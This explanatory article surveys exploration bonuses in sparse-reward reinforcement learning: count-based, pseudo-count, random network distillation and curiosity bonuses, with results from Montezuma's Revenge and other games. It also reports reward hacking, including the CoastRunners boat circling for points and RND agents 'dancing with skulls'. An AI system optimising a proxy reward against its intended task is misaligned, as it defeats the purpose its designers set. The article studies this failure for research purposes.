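# Exploration bonuses in sparse-reward reinforcement learning, and how agents come to pursue the bonus instead of the task

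## Sparse rewards, exploration bonuses and what reward hacking means here

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It works well when rewards are frequent. In many games and practical tasks, however, rewards are rare and come only after a long series of correct actions, and an agent that has never received a reward has nothing to learn from. Since the early 1990s, researchers have addressed this problem by adding an artificial reward for exploring, called an exploration bonus. The agent may earn it by reaching places it has seldom seen, encountering events it failed to predict, or improving its own predictions. These bonuses have helped agents find rewards they would otherwise have missed, but they have also led some agents to keep collecting the bonus and neglect the task.

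In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of methods that change rewards during training, Bahrpeyma (2026) still counts sparse and delayed rewards among the central obstacles to efficient learning.

### States, policies and returns

A state is the situation the agent is in, such as the arrangement of pieces on a board or the picture on a game's screen. At each time step the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state (sometimes partly at random), and the agent receives a number called the reward. An episode is one run from a starting state to an ending, such as a solved maze, a lost life or a time limit.

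The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A policy's return is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor, gamma, once per step of delay. With gamma at 0.99, a reward of 1 a hundred steps ahead counts for about 0.37 now. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. The value function gives the expected return from each state. The agent has to estimate this function, and the component that does so is often called the critic.

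The value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus gamma times the value of the state that follows. To learn these values, the agent updates its estimate for the old state after each step, moving it towards the reward it just received plus gamma times its estimate for the new state. Over many episodes, a reward at the end of a maze spreads backwards one state at a time, until the states near the entrance have useful values. But if the estimates began at zero and every reward so far has been zero, each update leaves the estimate at zero.

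### Why random trial fails

Suppose an agent in a corridor of ten squares has two actions at each step. One moves it forward, and the other drops it into a pit and ends the episode. The only reward is 1, for reaching the last square. Until the agent first succeeds, neither action looks better than the other, so it can only guess. Its chance of guessing right ten times in a row is one in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024. With twenty squares, the chance falls to one in 2^20, or about one in a million. It would be just as low with ten squares if the agent had four actions and only one moved it forward.

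The pit makes the reward hard to reach as much as the distance does. If a wrong move only sent the agent back a square, random moves would cover the ten squares in roughly a hundred steps. Random exploration fails when the reward is far away and mistakes on the way are hard to undo.

Most learning algorithms deliberately include some randomness. A common rule, epsilon-greedy, takes the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random action now and then. This adds nothing in the corridor, because without a first reward the estimates are all equal and the agent is already choosing at random. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write that such simple methods are enough in some environments but tend to leave the agent stuck with a poor policy when rewards are sparse and transitions are noisy. In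 the worst case, according to Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, the agent may never learn a viable policy.

### The composite reward

The remedy is to train the agent on a sum:

r = task reward + beta × bonus

The environment gives the task reward, such as game points, and the agent's learning system computes the bonus. Beta, the bonus coefficient, sets the bonus's weight relative to the task reward, and r is the composite reward. Papers usually call the task reward "extrinsic", the bonus "intrinsic", and the whole approach intrinsic motivation. The learning algorithm needs no other change, since it treats r like any other reward.

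The simplest bonus uses a table with one counter per state and gives 1/√n for a state the agent has visited n times. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5, and the hundredth 0.1. The bonus uses a square root because the error of an average over n samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the bonus roughly tracks how uncertain the agent should still be. Caron and colleagues trace a similar bonus, beta/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state-action pair, to 2008 work by Strehl and Littman, who used it to prove guarantees about how efficiently an agent learns.

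In the corridor, the count bonus gives the agent a reason to move forward long before it has seen the goal, which the task reward could not do. After 64 random attempts, the agent has stood on the first square about 32 times, the second 16 times, the third 8 times and the sixth perhaps once. The corresponding bonuses are 0.18, 0.25, 0.35 and 1, so the bonus rises with every step forward. The pit, where nearly every attempt has ended, gives about 0.13. Once the agent reaches the sixth square reliably, it has only four moves left to guess, and a guess at four moves succeeds once in 16 attempts. These figures are idealised, since a real agent needs time to learn from each bonus, but they show how the bonus can let the agent advance a few squares at a time, whereas random search needs twice as many attempts for each extra square.

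Counting visits to each state helps little when the state is a screen of pixels, because almost no screen recurs exactly. For large games, researchers instead estimate how familiar a screen is, or use a predictive model's error as a sign of novelty.

The idea of rewarding prediction error predates these games. In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, Schmidhuber (1991) proposed rewarding a controller for every mismatch between its model of the world and what then happened. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), he rewarded improvement in the model instead, because a system that seeks errors will fixate on whatever is inherently unpredictable. This weakness is now called the noisy-TV problem. Roboticists adopted the version based on improvement. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) presented one such mechanism, Intelligent Adaptive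 Curiosity, in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, and Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues tested it on a real robot in *The Playground Experiment*.

### A goal and a screen

A small example shows the drawback of adding the bonus to the task reward. An agent stands in front of a screen, ten steps from a goal. Reaching the goal gives a task reward of 1 and ends the episode. With gamma at 0.99, the goal is worth 0.99^10, or about 0.90. Watching the screen gives no task reward but yields a bonus of 0.1 at every step, indefinitely. The path to the goal is already familiar, so walking it yields no bonus.

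A bonus of 0.1 per step, received forever, has a discounted return of 0.1 + 0.099 + 0.098 and so on, or 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. Watching the screen forever therefore has a composite return of 10 × beta, which exceeds the return from walking to the goal once beta is above about 0.09. At a beta of 0.2, watching forever has a composite return of 2 and a task return of zero, while walking to the goal has a composite return of 0.90.

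Watching for a while and then leaving is no better. One more step in front of the screen adds 0.1 × beta but delays the goal by one step, which reduces the return from the goal by one per cent of 0.90, or roughly 0.009. Since nothing about the screen changes, if staying another step is worthwhile once, it is worthwhile at every later step too.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, say the usual fix is to lower beta until the bad behaviour disappears. They object that this may weaken the bonus where it is useful and, in general, doesn't guarantee that the best policies stay the same. The example supports their objection, because the safe range for beta depends on how far away the goal is, which the designer may not know before the agent has found it.

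| Steps to the goal | Value of the goal at gamma 0.99 | Beta above which the screen wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.061 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.037 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.013 |

The bonus has to be smaller when the reward is more distant, which is also when the agent most needs a bonus.

### Temporary and permanent distortion

Now suppose the screen gives the count bonus, 1/√n on the nth visit, with beta at 0.1. If the bonus stayed at its current level over the whole horizon, the screen would be worth 0.1 × (1/√n) × 100, or 10/√n. That is 10 at the first visit, far more than the goal's 0.90. It drops below 0.90 after roughly 120 visits, and from then on the agent does best by walking to the goal.

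Treating the shrinking bonus as constant gives the same answer as a more careful calculation. An agent that knows the bonus will shrink should stay for one more step as long as 0.1/√n exceeds the 0.009 it loses by waiting, and this condition also fails after about 120 visits. The speed of the decline matters far more. A bonus that shrank as 1/n instead of 1/√n would keep the agent there for only about 11 visits. Raising gamma to 0.999 would reduce the loss from waiting and increase the 120 visits to about 10,000.

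The constant bonus permanently changes which policy is best, so further training does not help, and a better learning algorithm will only find the screen more dependably. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) make the general point in *BAMDP Shaping* that stronger algorithms may be better at finding such behaviour. The count bonus, by contrast, causes a distraction that wears off. Caron and colleagues conclude that a bonus should help early in training and then fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings, since a persistent one may bias the final policy. In their analysis, the trouble starts when a bonus fails to separate ignorance, which more experience removes, from randomness in the environment, which experience cannot remove.

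A fading bonus only partly solves the problem. Ten thousand visits to one screen, and as many to every other novelty in a large game, could use up most of the training time. The bonus can also fade before the agent finds the task reward, leaving it again with no reward to learn from. And the counter has to run throughout training. If it restarted with each episode, the best policy for the composite reward would be to watch for about 120 steps in every episode before going to the goal. That delay would cut the task return from 0.90 to about 0.27, even though the bonus declines within each episode.

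The count bonus also complicates theory because it depends on everything the agent has done so far, not only on its current state and action. Forbes and colleagues (2025) observe that nearly all bonuses of this family share that property. The best action in the same state can therefore differ between the fiftieth visit and the two-hundredth. Proofs about optimal policies usually assume a fixed reward function, so they need extra work to apply here.

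### Reward hacking

Lidayan and colleagues define reward hacking as convergence to behaviour that maximises the composite reward to the detriment of the real one. Forbes and colleagues use the term in nearly the same way, for optimising the added reward at the expense of the task reward. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) states that the policy that maximises the sum of two rewards need not maximise either one alone. But some added rewards leave the set of optimal policies for the task unchanged, and researchers call these optimality-preserving. The classic example is potential-based shaping, which adds the discount factor gamma times a score for the next state, minus the score for the current state.

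Under this definition, behaviour counts as reward hacking only if it persists at convergence and is really good for the composite reward. An agent that spends its first 120 visits in front of the screen and then walks to the goal may have explored inefficiently, but it has not hacked the reward. Nor has an agent that scores badly because it never found the goal or because its training was unstable. A low game score in the presence of a bonus is therefore weak evidence by itself. The evidence is stronger if the poor play earns more composite reward than good play would, or if it goes away when the experimenter removes the bonus and changes nothing else.

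Even then, the size of the harm is hard to measure. The natural comparison is with the best task return any policy could achieve, but *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* notes that this return is unknown during training. Experimenters therefore mostly have to compare one trained agent with another.

Elsewhere in machine learning, "reward hacking" has a wider meaning: any case where a system does well on a stand-in for the intended goal and badly on the goal itself. The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are meant to finish the course quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. Clark and Amodei had assumed that an agent with a high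 score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* cites the boat as a case of optimising a proxy, and in that broad sense the agent at the screen is another. But the two failures have different causes. The boat had no exploration bonus. It got the highest score, and so did very well on the task reward as defined here, because the game's points were a poor measure of racing. The agent at the screen has a sound task reward but fails to earn it because its designers added a bonus. Setting beta to zero would send that agent to the goal, provided it had already learned the way.

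Not all accounts of the boat make this distinction. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward added to the agent's real objective, which would make this a case of a badly chosen bonus. Clark and Amodei say the points were the game's own score, and their account is preferable because they ran the experiment.

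## Montezuma's Revenge: what count and novelty bonuses achieved, and the risky play they produced

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari 2600 game in which the player moves through chambers, collecting keys and jewels and avoiding traps. It became the standard test of exploration because ordinary learning agents scored almost nothing in it, and exploration bonuses had their best-known success there. Researchers also noticed a trained agent taking pointless risks in the game once it had collected every task reward it had learned to get.

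### The game

Each of the game's three levels has 24 rooms arranged in a pyramid. The player starts near the top and completes the level by reaching a particular room in the bottom row. Points come from a few events, such as picking up a key, and even a perfect player has to take hundreds of steps between some of them.

Reaching the first key takes a long chain of correct actions. According to *Paused Agent Replay Refresh* (2022), a player needs about 300 frames to get there, so an agent that chooses one action every four frames needs at least 75 actions to earn its first points. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) breaks the route into five stages: down a ladder, down a rope, down another ladder, over a moving skull and up a third ladder. As in the corridor, the chances of passing each stage multiply, and the paper estimates that random actions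 earn a reward only about once in half a million steps.

DQN, an early agent that used a neural network to estimate the value of each action from the screen, did well on many Atari games. Montezuma's Revenge was the only game in which it scored 0 per cent of the human average, as OpenAI notes in a blog post about its later work on the game.

The game's difficulty depends on how long an agent can play. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, observe that even a random agent leaves the first room every few million steps, and that several methods with no special exploration reliably average about 2,500 points. Over 500 million steps, random play would find the first key about a thousand times, which is enough to learn from. An agent can therefore make some progress without a bonus, so the useful comparison is how far each agent gets past the first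 few rewards and how much play it needs.

### Counting screens that never repeat

Screens of pixels almost never recur, so Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the visit count with a pseudo-count. They derived it from a density model, which assigns a probability to any screen based on the screens the agent has seen so far. Their model shrank each screen to 42 by 42 grey pixels, predicted each pixel from a few of its neighbours and multiplied the resulting probabilities. Because it learned local patterns, it could give a fairly high probability to a new screen made of familiar parts.

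Let p be the probability that the model gives a screen now, and p′ the probability it would give the same screen after one more sighting. The pseudo-count is the number of past visits that would explain these two values. If the agent had seen the screen N times among n screens in all, then

p = N/n and p′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

Two equations are enough to find the two unknowns. Replacing N with n × p in the second equation gives n = (1 − p′)/(p′ − p), and multiplying that by p gives the pseudo-count:

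N = p × (1 − p′)/(p′ − p)

Suppose the model gives a screen a probability of 2 per cent. If one more sighting would raise this to 3 per cent, n is 0.97/0.01, or 97, and N is 1.94, so the agent should treat the screen as if it had seen it about twice. If one more sighting would raise the probability only to 2.01 per cent, n is about 9,800 and N is about 196. Both screens start with the same probability, but the model has much more left to learn about the first.

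The probability of a whole screen is tiny in practice, so the pseudo-count depends almost entirely on the ratio of p′ to p. It is about 1 if a sighting doubles the probability, and about 100 if the sighting raises it by 1 per cent.

The bonus was beta/√(N + 0.01), where N is the pseudo-count and beta was 0.05. A new screen earned 0.5, the screen with a pseudo-count of 1.94 would earn about 0.036, and the one with 196 about 0.004. The 0.01 prevents division by zero and caps the bonus at 0.5.

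The pseudo-count also connects counting to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding an agent when its model improves, because it is low exactly where one more observation changes the model a lot. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of density models, a bonus of 1/√N is at least as large as the information the model gains from the observation.

The formula works only if the density model never lowers a screen's probability after a sighting, since that would make the pseudo-count negative. The follow-up study *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) adds that the model must learn more slowly over time. At a constant learning rate, the model would keep changing its estimate of a screen however often the agent saw it, so the pseudo-count would stop growing and the bonus would never fade.

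Bellemare and colleagues first checked the method on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The chicken alternated between waiting at the bottom and walking up, switching every 250,000 frames. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero at the first crossing. It grew roughly in line with the number of crossings and stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position, which the chicken occupied far more often. But both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, and the ratio between them differed from the true ratio. Pseudo-counts can rank screens by familiarity, but they don't reliably measure the number of visits.

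### Fifteen rooms instead of two

Bellemare and colleagues then trained a version of DQN on Montezuma's Revenge with and without the bonus. They recorded which rooms each agent entered by reading the game's memory, which the agents could not see. After 50 million frames, the agent without the bonus had entered two rooms and the agent with it 15. The agent with the bonus averaged 2,461 points at that stage and 3,439 after 100 million frames, more than any earlier published agent. One run consistently scored 6,600.

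The bonus was the difference between the two agents, but their scores also depended on how they learned. Both learned partly from the total reward that actually followed each action, which spreads information about a distant reward back to earlier actions faster than step-by-step updates do. Without this change to the learning algorithm, the agent with the bonus still explored much more than the agent without it, but its value estimates became inaccurate and its performance soon fell.

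The researchers also compared 1/√N with 1/N, using a different learning algorithm on 60 games. By 200 million frames, 1/√N had given better results than no bonus, while 1/N did poorly. They suspected that 1/N shrinks too abruptly, though they wanted more experiments to confirm it. The faster-fading bonus seems to have been worse in these games, even though a slower one keeps an agent in front of a worthless screen for longer, as the earlier example showed.

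### Random network distillation

Density models were hard to run at the scale that reinforcement learning had reached by 2018, with hundreds of copies of a game playing at once. Burda and colleagues replaced them with two neural networks, in a method called random network distillation (RND). It computes the bonus as follows:

1. Before training, the designers create a target network with random weights, which they never change. It converts each screen into a list of numbers. The numbers have no particular meaning, but the same screen always produces the same list.
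2. A predictor network receives the same screen and learns to reproduce the target's list. Its training data are the screens the agent has visited.
3. The bonus for reaching a screen is the squared difference between the two lists.
4. As the agent sees more screens of the same kind, the predictor improves on them and their bonus shrinks. On unfamiliar screens its error, and so the bonus, remains high.

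Burda and colleagues tested whether the error measures novelty by training a predictor on images of handwritten digits. Most were zeros, which stood for familiar states, and a varying number showed another digit. The more examples of that digit the predictor had trained on, the lower its error on new images of it. The test also partly answered the objection that a perfect learner could copy the target network exactly and reduce the bonus to zero everywhere, even in rooms the agent had never entered. Ordinary training did not generalise that far in the digit test.

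A fixed random network cannot adapt its weights to a game whose screens are unusually dark or uniform, so Burda and colleagues subtracted a running mean from each pixel, divided by a running standard deviation and limited the result to between −5 and 5. They also divided the bonus by a running estimate of how much its returns varied. The raw error differs greatly between games and between early and late training, so without this step the same beta could be too large in one game and too small in another.

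The agent learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that adjusts the policy according to whether actions led to better or worse results than the critic predicted. For RND, the critic had two value heads. One estimated the future task reward and the other the future bonus, and their sum was the value of the composite reward. Training weighted the task reward at 2 and the bonus at 1, equivalent to a beta of 0.5. It also limited each task reward to between −1 and 1, so large rewards counted no more than small ones.

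Separate value heads let the designers use different discount factors for the two rewards. They also let the bonus continue past the end of a game while the task reward stopped there.

### Why the bonus continues after "game over"

In the usual episodic treatment, the return stops at "game over", so the critic assigns the end of the game a value of zero, whatever the agent might do in the next game. In a non-episodic treatment, the return continues into the next game, and its first screen is treated as following the last screen of this one.

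Burda and colleagues argue that the bonus should be non-episodic. They imagine a player attempting a difficult jump towards what may be a secret room. If she fails, the game ends, but she can play again and loses only the time it takes to get back. An agent with an episodic bonus would value everything after the failure at zero and might never attempt the jump.

The discount factor determines how much this helps. If the agent needs 300 actions to return to the jump after a failure, the bonus beyond it keeps 5 per cent of its value at a gamma of 0.99 and 74 per cent at 0.999.

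Bellemare and colleagues had already found that treating a lost life as the end of an episode could hurt performance in this game. They point out that losing a life is very different from starting the game again. In tests they call anecdotal, an agent trained with their bonus averaged 142.5 points after 200 million frames when each lost life ended the episode, and about 1,127 when only the end of the game did. Both tests included random disturbances to the agent's actions.

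Returns from the task reward should stop at "game over" because otherwise the agent could benefit from repeatedly collecting an early reward and restarting the game. Suppose that it can collect a reward of 1 at step 100 and another at step 500, and that it can end the game at either point. With gamma at 0.999, the two rewards are worth 0.90 and 0.61 at the start of the game. If returns stop at "game over", collecting both is better than ending the game after the first, at 1.51 against 0.90.

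If returns continue past the end of a game, an agent that dies right after collecting the nearer reward can collect it again every 100 steps, for a total value of about 9.5. Collecting both rewards before each restart yields about 3.8. The best policy is then to die on purpose after the nearer reward, although this halves the score of every game.

OpenAI's researchers created these conditions by accident when a bug set an array to zero, which made the task returns non-episodic. OpenAI says they discovered the bug after noticing that the estimated value of future task reward looked suspiciously periodic. In its post, OpenAI does not say whether the agent had begun to die deliberately.

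The bonus is less open to the same abuse because an agent that kept restarting would see the same opening rooms each time, and the bonus for those rooms would shrink towards zero.

### What RND achieved

Most of the experiments ran 128 copies of the game in parallel, for a total of 1.97 billion frames, or about 490 million actions. A quarter of the time, the game repeated the agent's previous action instead of the chosen one. This standard precaution, called sticky actions, was meant to keep agents from memorising one sequence of moves.

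Burda and colleagues first trained agents on the bonus alone, with no task reward. These agents still consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms. With a non-episodic bonus and a gamma of 0.999, one run found 21 rooms, and four out of five runs reached a best score of 6,700. The agents picked up keys because keys opened doors to unfamiliar rooms, so pursuing novelty also earned points. But the scores did not stay high, because once picking up an object had become routine, the agents had no reason to keep doing it without a task reward.

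With both the task reward and the bonus, the best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally completed the first level. Making the bonus non-episodic increased the number of rooms found but left the average score about the same. Separate value heads were useful only because they allowed agents to combine an episodic task reward with a non-episodic bonus. When both rewards were episodic, a single head did slightly better, which the researchers had not expected.

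The discount factors had a larger effect. Raising gamma for the task reward from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score, as expected in a game whose rewards are hundreds of steps apart. Raising it for the bonus as well made the results worse, even though agents trained on the bonus alone had found more rooms at 0.999. Burda and colleagues note this conflict but don't resolve it. They also found that the same settings could give very different averages over five runs and over ten, so small differences between versions of this agent mean little. One reason for the variation is that a single early choice, such as leaving the first room by the left or the right door, could shape a whole run.

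The comparison with PPO alone covered six hard games. The table gives the average final scores.

| Game | PPO with RND | PPO without a bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |

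In Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus more than tripled the agent's score, raising it well above the human average. In Pitfall!, the agent found no positive rewards with or without the bonus.

More parallel play raised the scores further. With 1,024 copies of the game, the average was 10,070 and the best run averaged 14,415. A smaller but longer experiment produced one run that visited all 24 rooms, completed the first level once and reached 17,500 points. In the larger experiments, the researchers discarded part of the predictor's training data so that the bonus would fade no faster than it had with fewer copies. The agent has to exploit each novelty before its bonus fades, and more parallel play gave it more experience to learn from in that time.

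These were records for 2018 among agents that had neither human demonstrations nor access to the game's internal state. Salimans and Chen reached 74,500 points that year by starting each training game from a point in a recorded human game, though their agent averaged only 10,000 with sticky actions. Uber's *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* reports more than 35,000 points without game-specific knowledge.

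The human average is also a modest standard. Salimans and Chen, who describe themselves as novices, recorded a game of 71,500 points using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. They say expert players have scored more than ten times as much without such a tool.

*Self-supervised network distillation* (Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš, 2023) supports the main result with a later replication, which retrained RND for 128 million steps, about a quarter of the original number. Averaged across runs, the highest score was 6,689, compared with 400 for the same agent without a bonus. However, the random target network distinguished different rooms well but gave similar outputs for different positions within a room, so the predictor soon learned to match it and the bonus faded.

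As a remedy, Pecháč and colleagues trained the target network too. They write that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first intrinsic-motivation method to complete the first level, but a run by Burda and colleagues that scored 17,500 points had done so five years earlier.

Even the strongest RND agents rarely completed the level. It contains four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works only once. The last room lies behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys for it by leaving two easier doors shut. Opening those easier doors gives an immediate task reward. According to Burda and colleagues, the exploration bonus for saving the keys was not large enough to outweigh that reward, and the agent saved them only rarely, by accident.

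### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues observed that once the trained agent had collected all the task rewards it could reliably obtain, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, passed in and out between laser gates, and stepped on and off bridges that periodically vanish. They called this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!.

Their tentative explanation is that dangerous situations are hard to get into and stay in, so they are rarer in the agent's past experience than safer ones, and the predictor has trained on them less. Consistent with this, the bonus recorded during one game jumped when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy, got past an obstacle, or lost a life.

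The design gave the agent little reason to avoid such risks. Losing a life did not end the episode, and the bonus continued even after "game over". Once the agent expected no further task reward, dying could not reduce its task reward. Any bonus near the skull, however small, then made the dance better than standing still.

The dance counts as reward hacking only if the agent gave up task reward for it. It began after the agent had collected the rewards it had learned to collect. If the agent would otherwise have stood still until the time limit, dancing didn't lower its score and was harmless.

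More points were available, however. An agent that loses its remaining lives to a skull cannot use them to find another room, and a player who knew the route would have gone on. Still, the agent did not know the route because it had not explored enough, and training without the bonus from the start made that failure worse, since PPO alone scored only 2,497. Burda and colleagues do not compare the composite reward from dancing with that from continuing, and they report no further training with the bonus switched off. They describe the dance from watching the agent and do not measure how often it occurred or how many points the agent lost by it.

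The dance could plausibly also be useful practice, though there is no direct evidence that it is. An agent that has jumped over a skull from many positions might cope better with the next one, and the route to the first key requires that jump. But this agent could already cross the early rooms reliably. It failed to finish the level because it needed to save two keys, and jumping over skulls would not teach it to do that. An experiment could test the value of practice by comparing agents that had danced with agents that had not, in a room new to both.

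Later authors judged the behaviour more harshly. Forbes and colleagues (2025) call it a version of the noisy-TV problem. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes RND as less susceptible to that problem but says that its agents still become noticeably "risk seeking". It says this happens after the agent has used up the easy bonuses, whereas Burda and colleagues say it happens after the agent has collected the task rewards it can reliably get. Both may be true late in training, when the agent has few easy bonuses or task rewards left to collect.

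The comparison with the television is only partly right, because RND's predictor has to match a fixed function of the current screen, so every screen is predictable in principle. If the agent kept meeting the skull in the same few positions, the predictor would learn them and the bonus would fade, as a count-based bonus would.

The attraction can last much longer, though. Lidayan and colleagues point out that a television showing an endless series of new images could trap an RND agent forever. A skull and a jumping figure can produce a great many combinations of positions, though not an endless number, and sticky actions vary the timing of every jump. Pecháč and colleagues saw something similar in Pitfall!, where moving creatures created so many different screens that the bonus declined very slowly. Scaling the bonus may prolong the effect further. RND divides the bonus by a number that shrinks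 as the typical bonus shrinks, so a small remaining difference between a dangerous screen and a safe one can still influence the agent.

If this explanation is right, the dance is a distraction that should wear off, though perhaps not within two billion frames. Later experiments in Montezuma's Revenge tested corrections meant to preserve the best policy. Because they change the bonus and measure the effect on the score, they come closer to testing whether such distractions lose the agent points.

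## Fifty-four environments played with curiosity as the only reward

With no task reward, RND agents found more than half the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. Before RND, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) had trained agents in 54 environments on a bonus alone and then checked how well they played. It used a different bonus, which rewarded an agent when its own model failed to predict what happened next.

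### Predicting the next screen

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, had introduced this version of the bonus a year earlier. It works as follows:

1. An embedding network turns the current screen into a list of numbers, called features.
2. A second network, the forward model, takes these features and the agent's action and predicts the features of the next screen.
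3. The game moves on, and the embedding network converts the screen that actually appears.
4. The bonus is the squared difference between the predicted and actual features, multiplied by a scaling factor.
5. The forward model learns from its error, so similar events earn less in future.

With two features, a prediction of (0.2, 0.7) and an outcome of (0.5, 0.3) would give a squared difference of 0.09 + 0.16, or 0.25.

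The choice of features determines what counts as surprising. Pathak and colleagues note that leaves moving in a breeze would pose the noisy-TV problem for an agent that predicts pixels. They distinguish things the agent can control, things it can't control but that can affect it (such as a car with another driver), and things like the leaves, which it can't control and which don't affect it. Good features would capture the first two kinds and ignore the third.

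To obtain such features, they trained the embedding network on a different problem, inverse dynamics, which means predicting which action the agent took between two consecutive screens. The leaves don't help with this, so training doesn't push the network to encode them. The other driver's car may not help either, so the features may leave it out even though it could hit the agent. Burda and colleagues list this as the weakness of inverse-dynamics features, which may omit important things that the agent cannot immediately affect.

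Pathak and colleagues tested the idea in VizDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom, on a map of nine rooms with a goal about 270 steps away. They replaced 40 per cent of the agent's view with white noise. The agent with inverse-dynamics features still achieved a perfect score, while the one that predicted pixels struggled, although it had solved the same task without the noise. The features were designed for noise like this, which the agent's actions do not affect. The test did not cover randomness that the agent can trigger itself.

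Burda and colleagues compared four kinds of features: raw pixels, inverse-dynamics features, random features from a fixed random network like RND's target, and features from a variational autoencoder. A variational autoencoder compresses each screen into a few numbers from which it can approximately rebuild the picture. They wanted features that were stable during training, compact enough to predict, and complete enough to include everything important.

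| Features | Stable | Compact | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Variational autoencoder | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inverse dynamics | No | Yes | Maybe |

Stability matters because the bonus can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to novelty if the embedding network is still changing the features while the forward model learns them. In a first comparison on eight Atari games and Super Mario Bros., pixels did badly in every game. The autoencoder was somewhat unstable and did no better than random or inverse-dynamics features, so the researchers continued with those two.

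The researchers had not expected random features to do so well. They attribute this to Atari screens being simple enough for an untrained network to preserve what matters. But inverse-dynamics features seemed to transfer better. When the researchers moved agents to a new Mario level with a night-time colour scheme, only the agent with inverse-dynamics features benefited from its earlier training.

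### Hiding the end of the game

The agents received neither the score nor the signal that normally marks the end of an episode. That signal would have given them a good deal of information about the task.

The curiosity bonus is a squared error, so it is never negative. If returns stop when the game ends, an agent collects more reward by staying alive, and it would learn to do so even if the bonus were a positive constant. Burda and colleagues point out that giving an agent a reward of 1 for every step it survives and 0 for dying is enough for a high score in Breakout, where a player who stays alive keeps breaking bricks. If the rewards were negative, the agent would try to end the game as soon as possible.

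Researchers in imitation learning, where an agent infers a reward from demonstrations, have run into the same problem. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for such methods, isolates it in an environment with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode. It should keep alternating if every reward is +1 and leave at once if every reward is −1. An algorithm that happens to assign negative rewards everywhere will do very well in the second version without learning anything about the task. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) proposes learning an explicit reward for the state after the episode ends instead of leaving it at zero.

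Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal, which made the bonus non-episodic, as it later was in RND. Their agents still avoided dying, because death returned them to the familiar opening of the game, where they earned little bonus. The paper says earlier experiments without task reward had neglected the information this signal leaks about the task, so some of the apparent success of curiosity in those experiments may have come from the leak.

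### What the agents learned to do

The 54 environments were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two versions of a three-dimensional maze. The agents learned with PPO, usually from 128 copies of the game at once. The researchers used the score only to evaluate the agents.

Agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games (36 of 48), and agents with random features did so in 70 per cent (about 34). The figures in the caption to the full set of learning curves are slightly lower, at about 71 and 67 per cent for most of training. Inverse-dynamics features beat random ones in 55 per cent of the games, which could easily happen by chance if the two methods were equally good.

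The agents did no better than random play in at least a quarter of the games, but in some of the others they scored about as well as agents trained on the game's score.

Breakout was one of the clearest successes. The player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, and the ball breaks bricks for points. Each broken brick leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict. Losing the last life restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. Breaking bricks and staying alive therefore increase the bonus, and a high score requires both. OpenAI reports that the bonus spiked when the agent saw new arrangements of bricks early in training, and again when it first cleared the level.

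Mario also rewards the player for moving on to new places. With 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In Bowling, the agent outplayed agents trained directly on the score, with each reward clipped to a limited range. OpenAI's researchers think the agent was attracted to the scoreboard, which flashes unpredictably after a strike. If so, the agent learned to bowl well to see the flashing, and it might have learned much less with a plain scoreboard.

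In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent could do worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that such failures may occur because the score has little to do with what the agent explores, or because the agent explores badly. They don't determine which explanation applies to these two games. Only the first would mean that the bonus led the agent away from the task, since a better learning algorithm might fix poor exploration.

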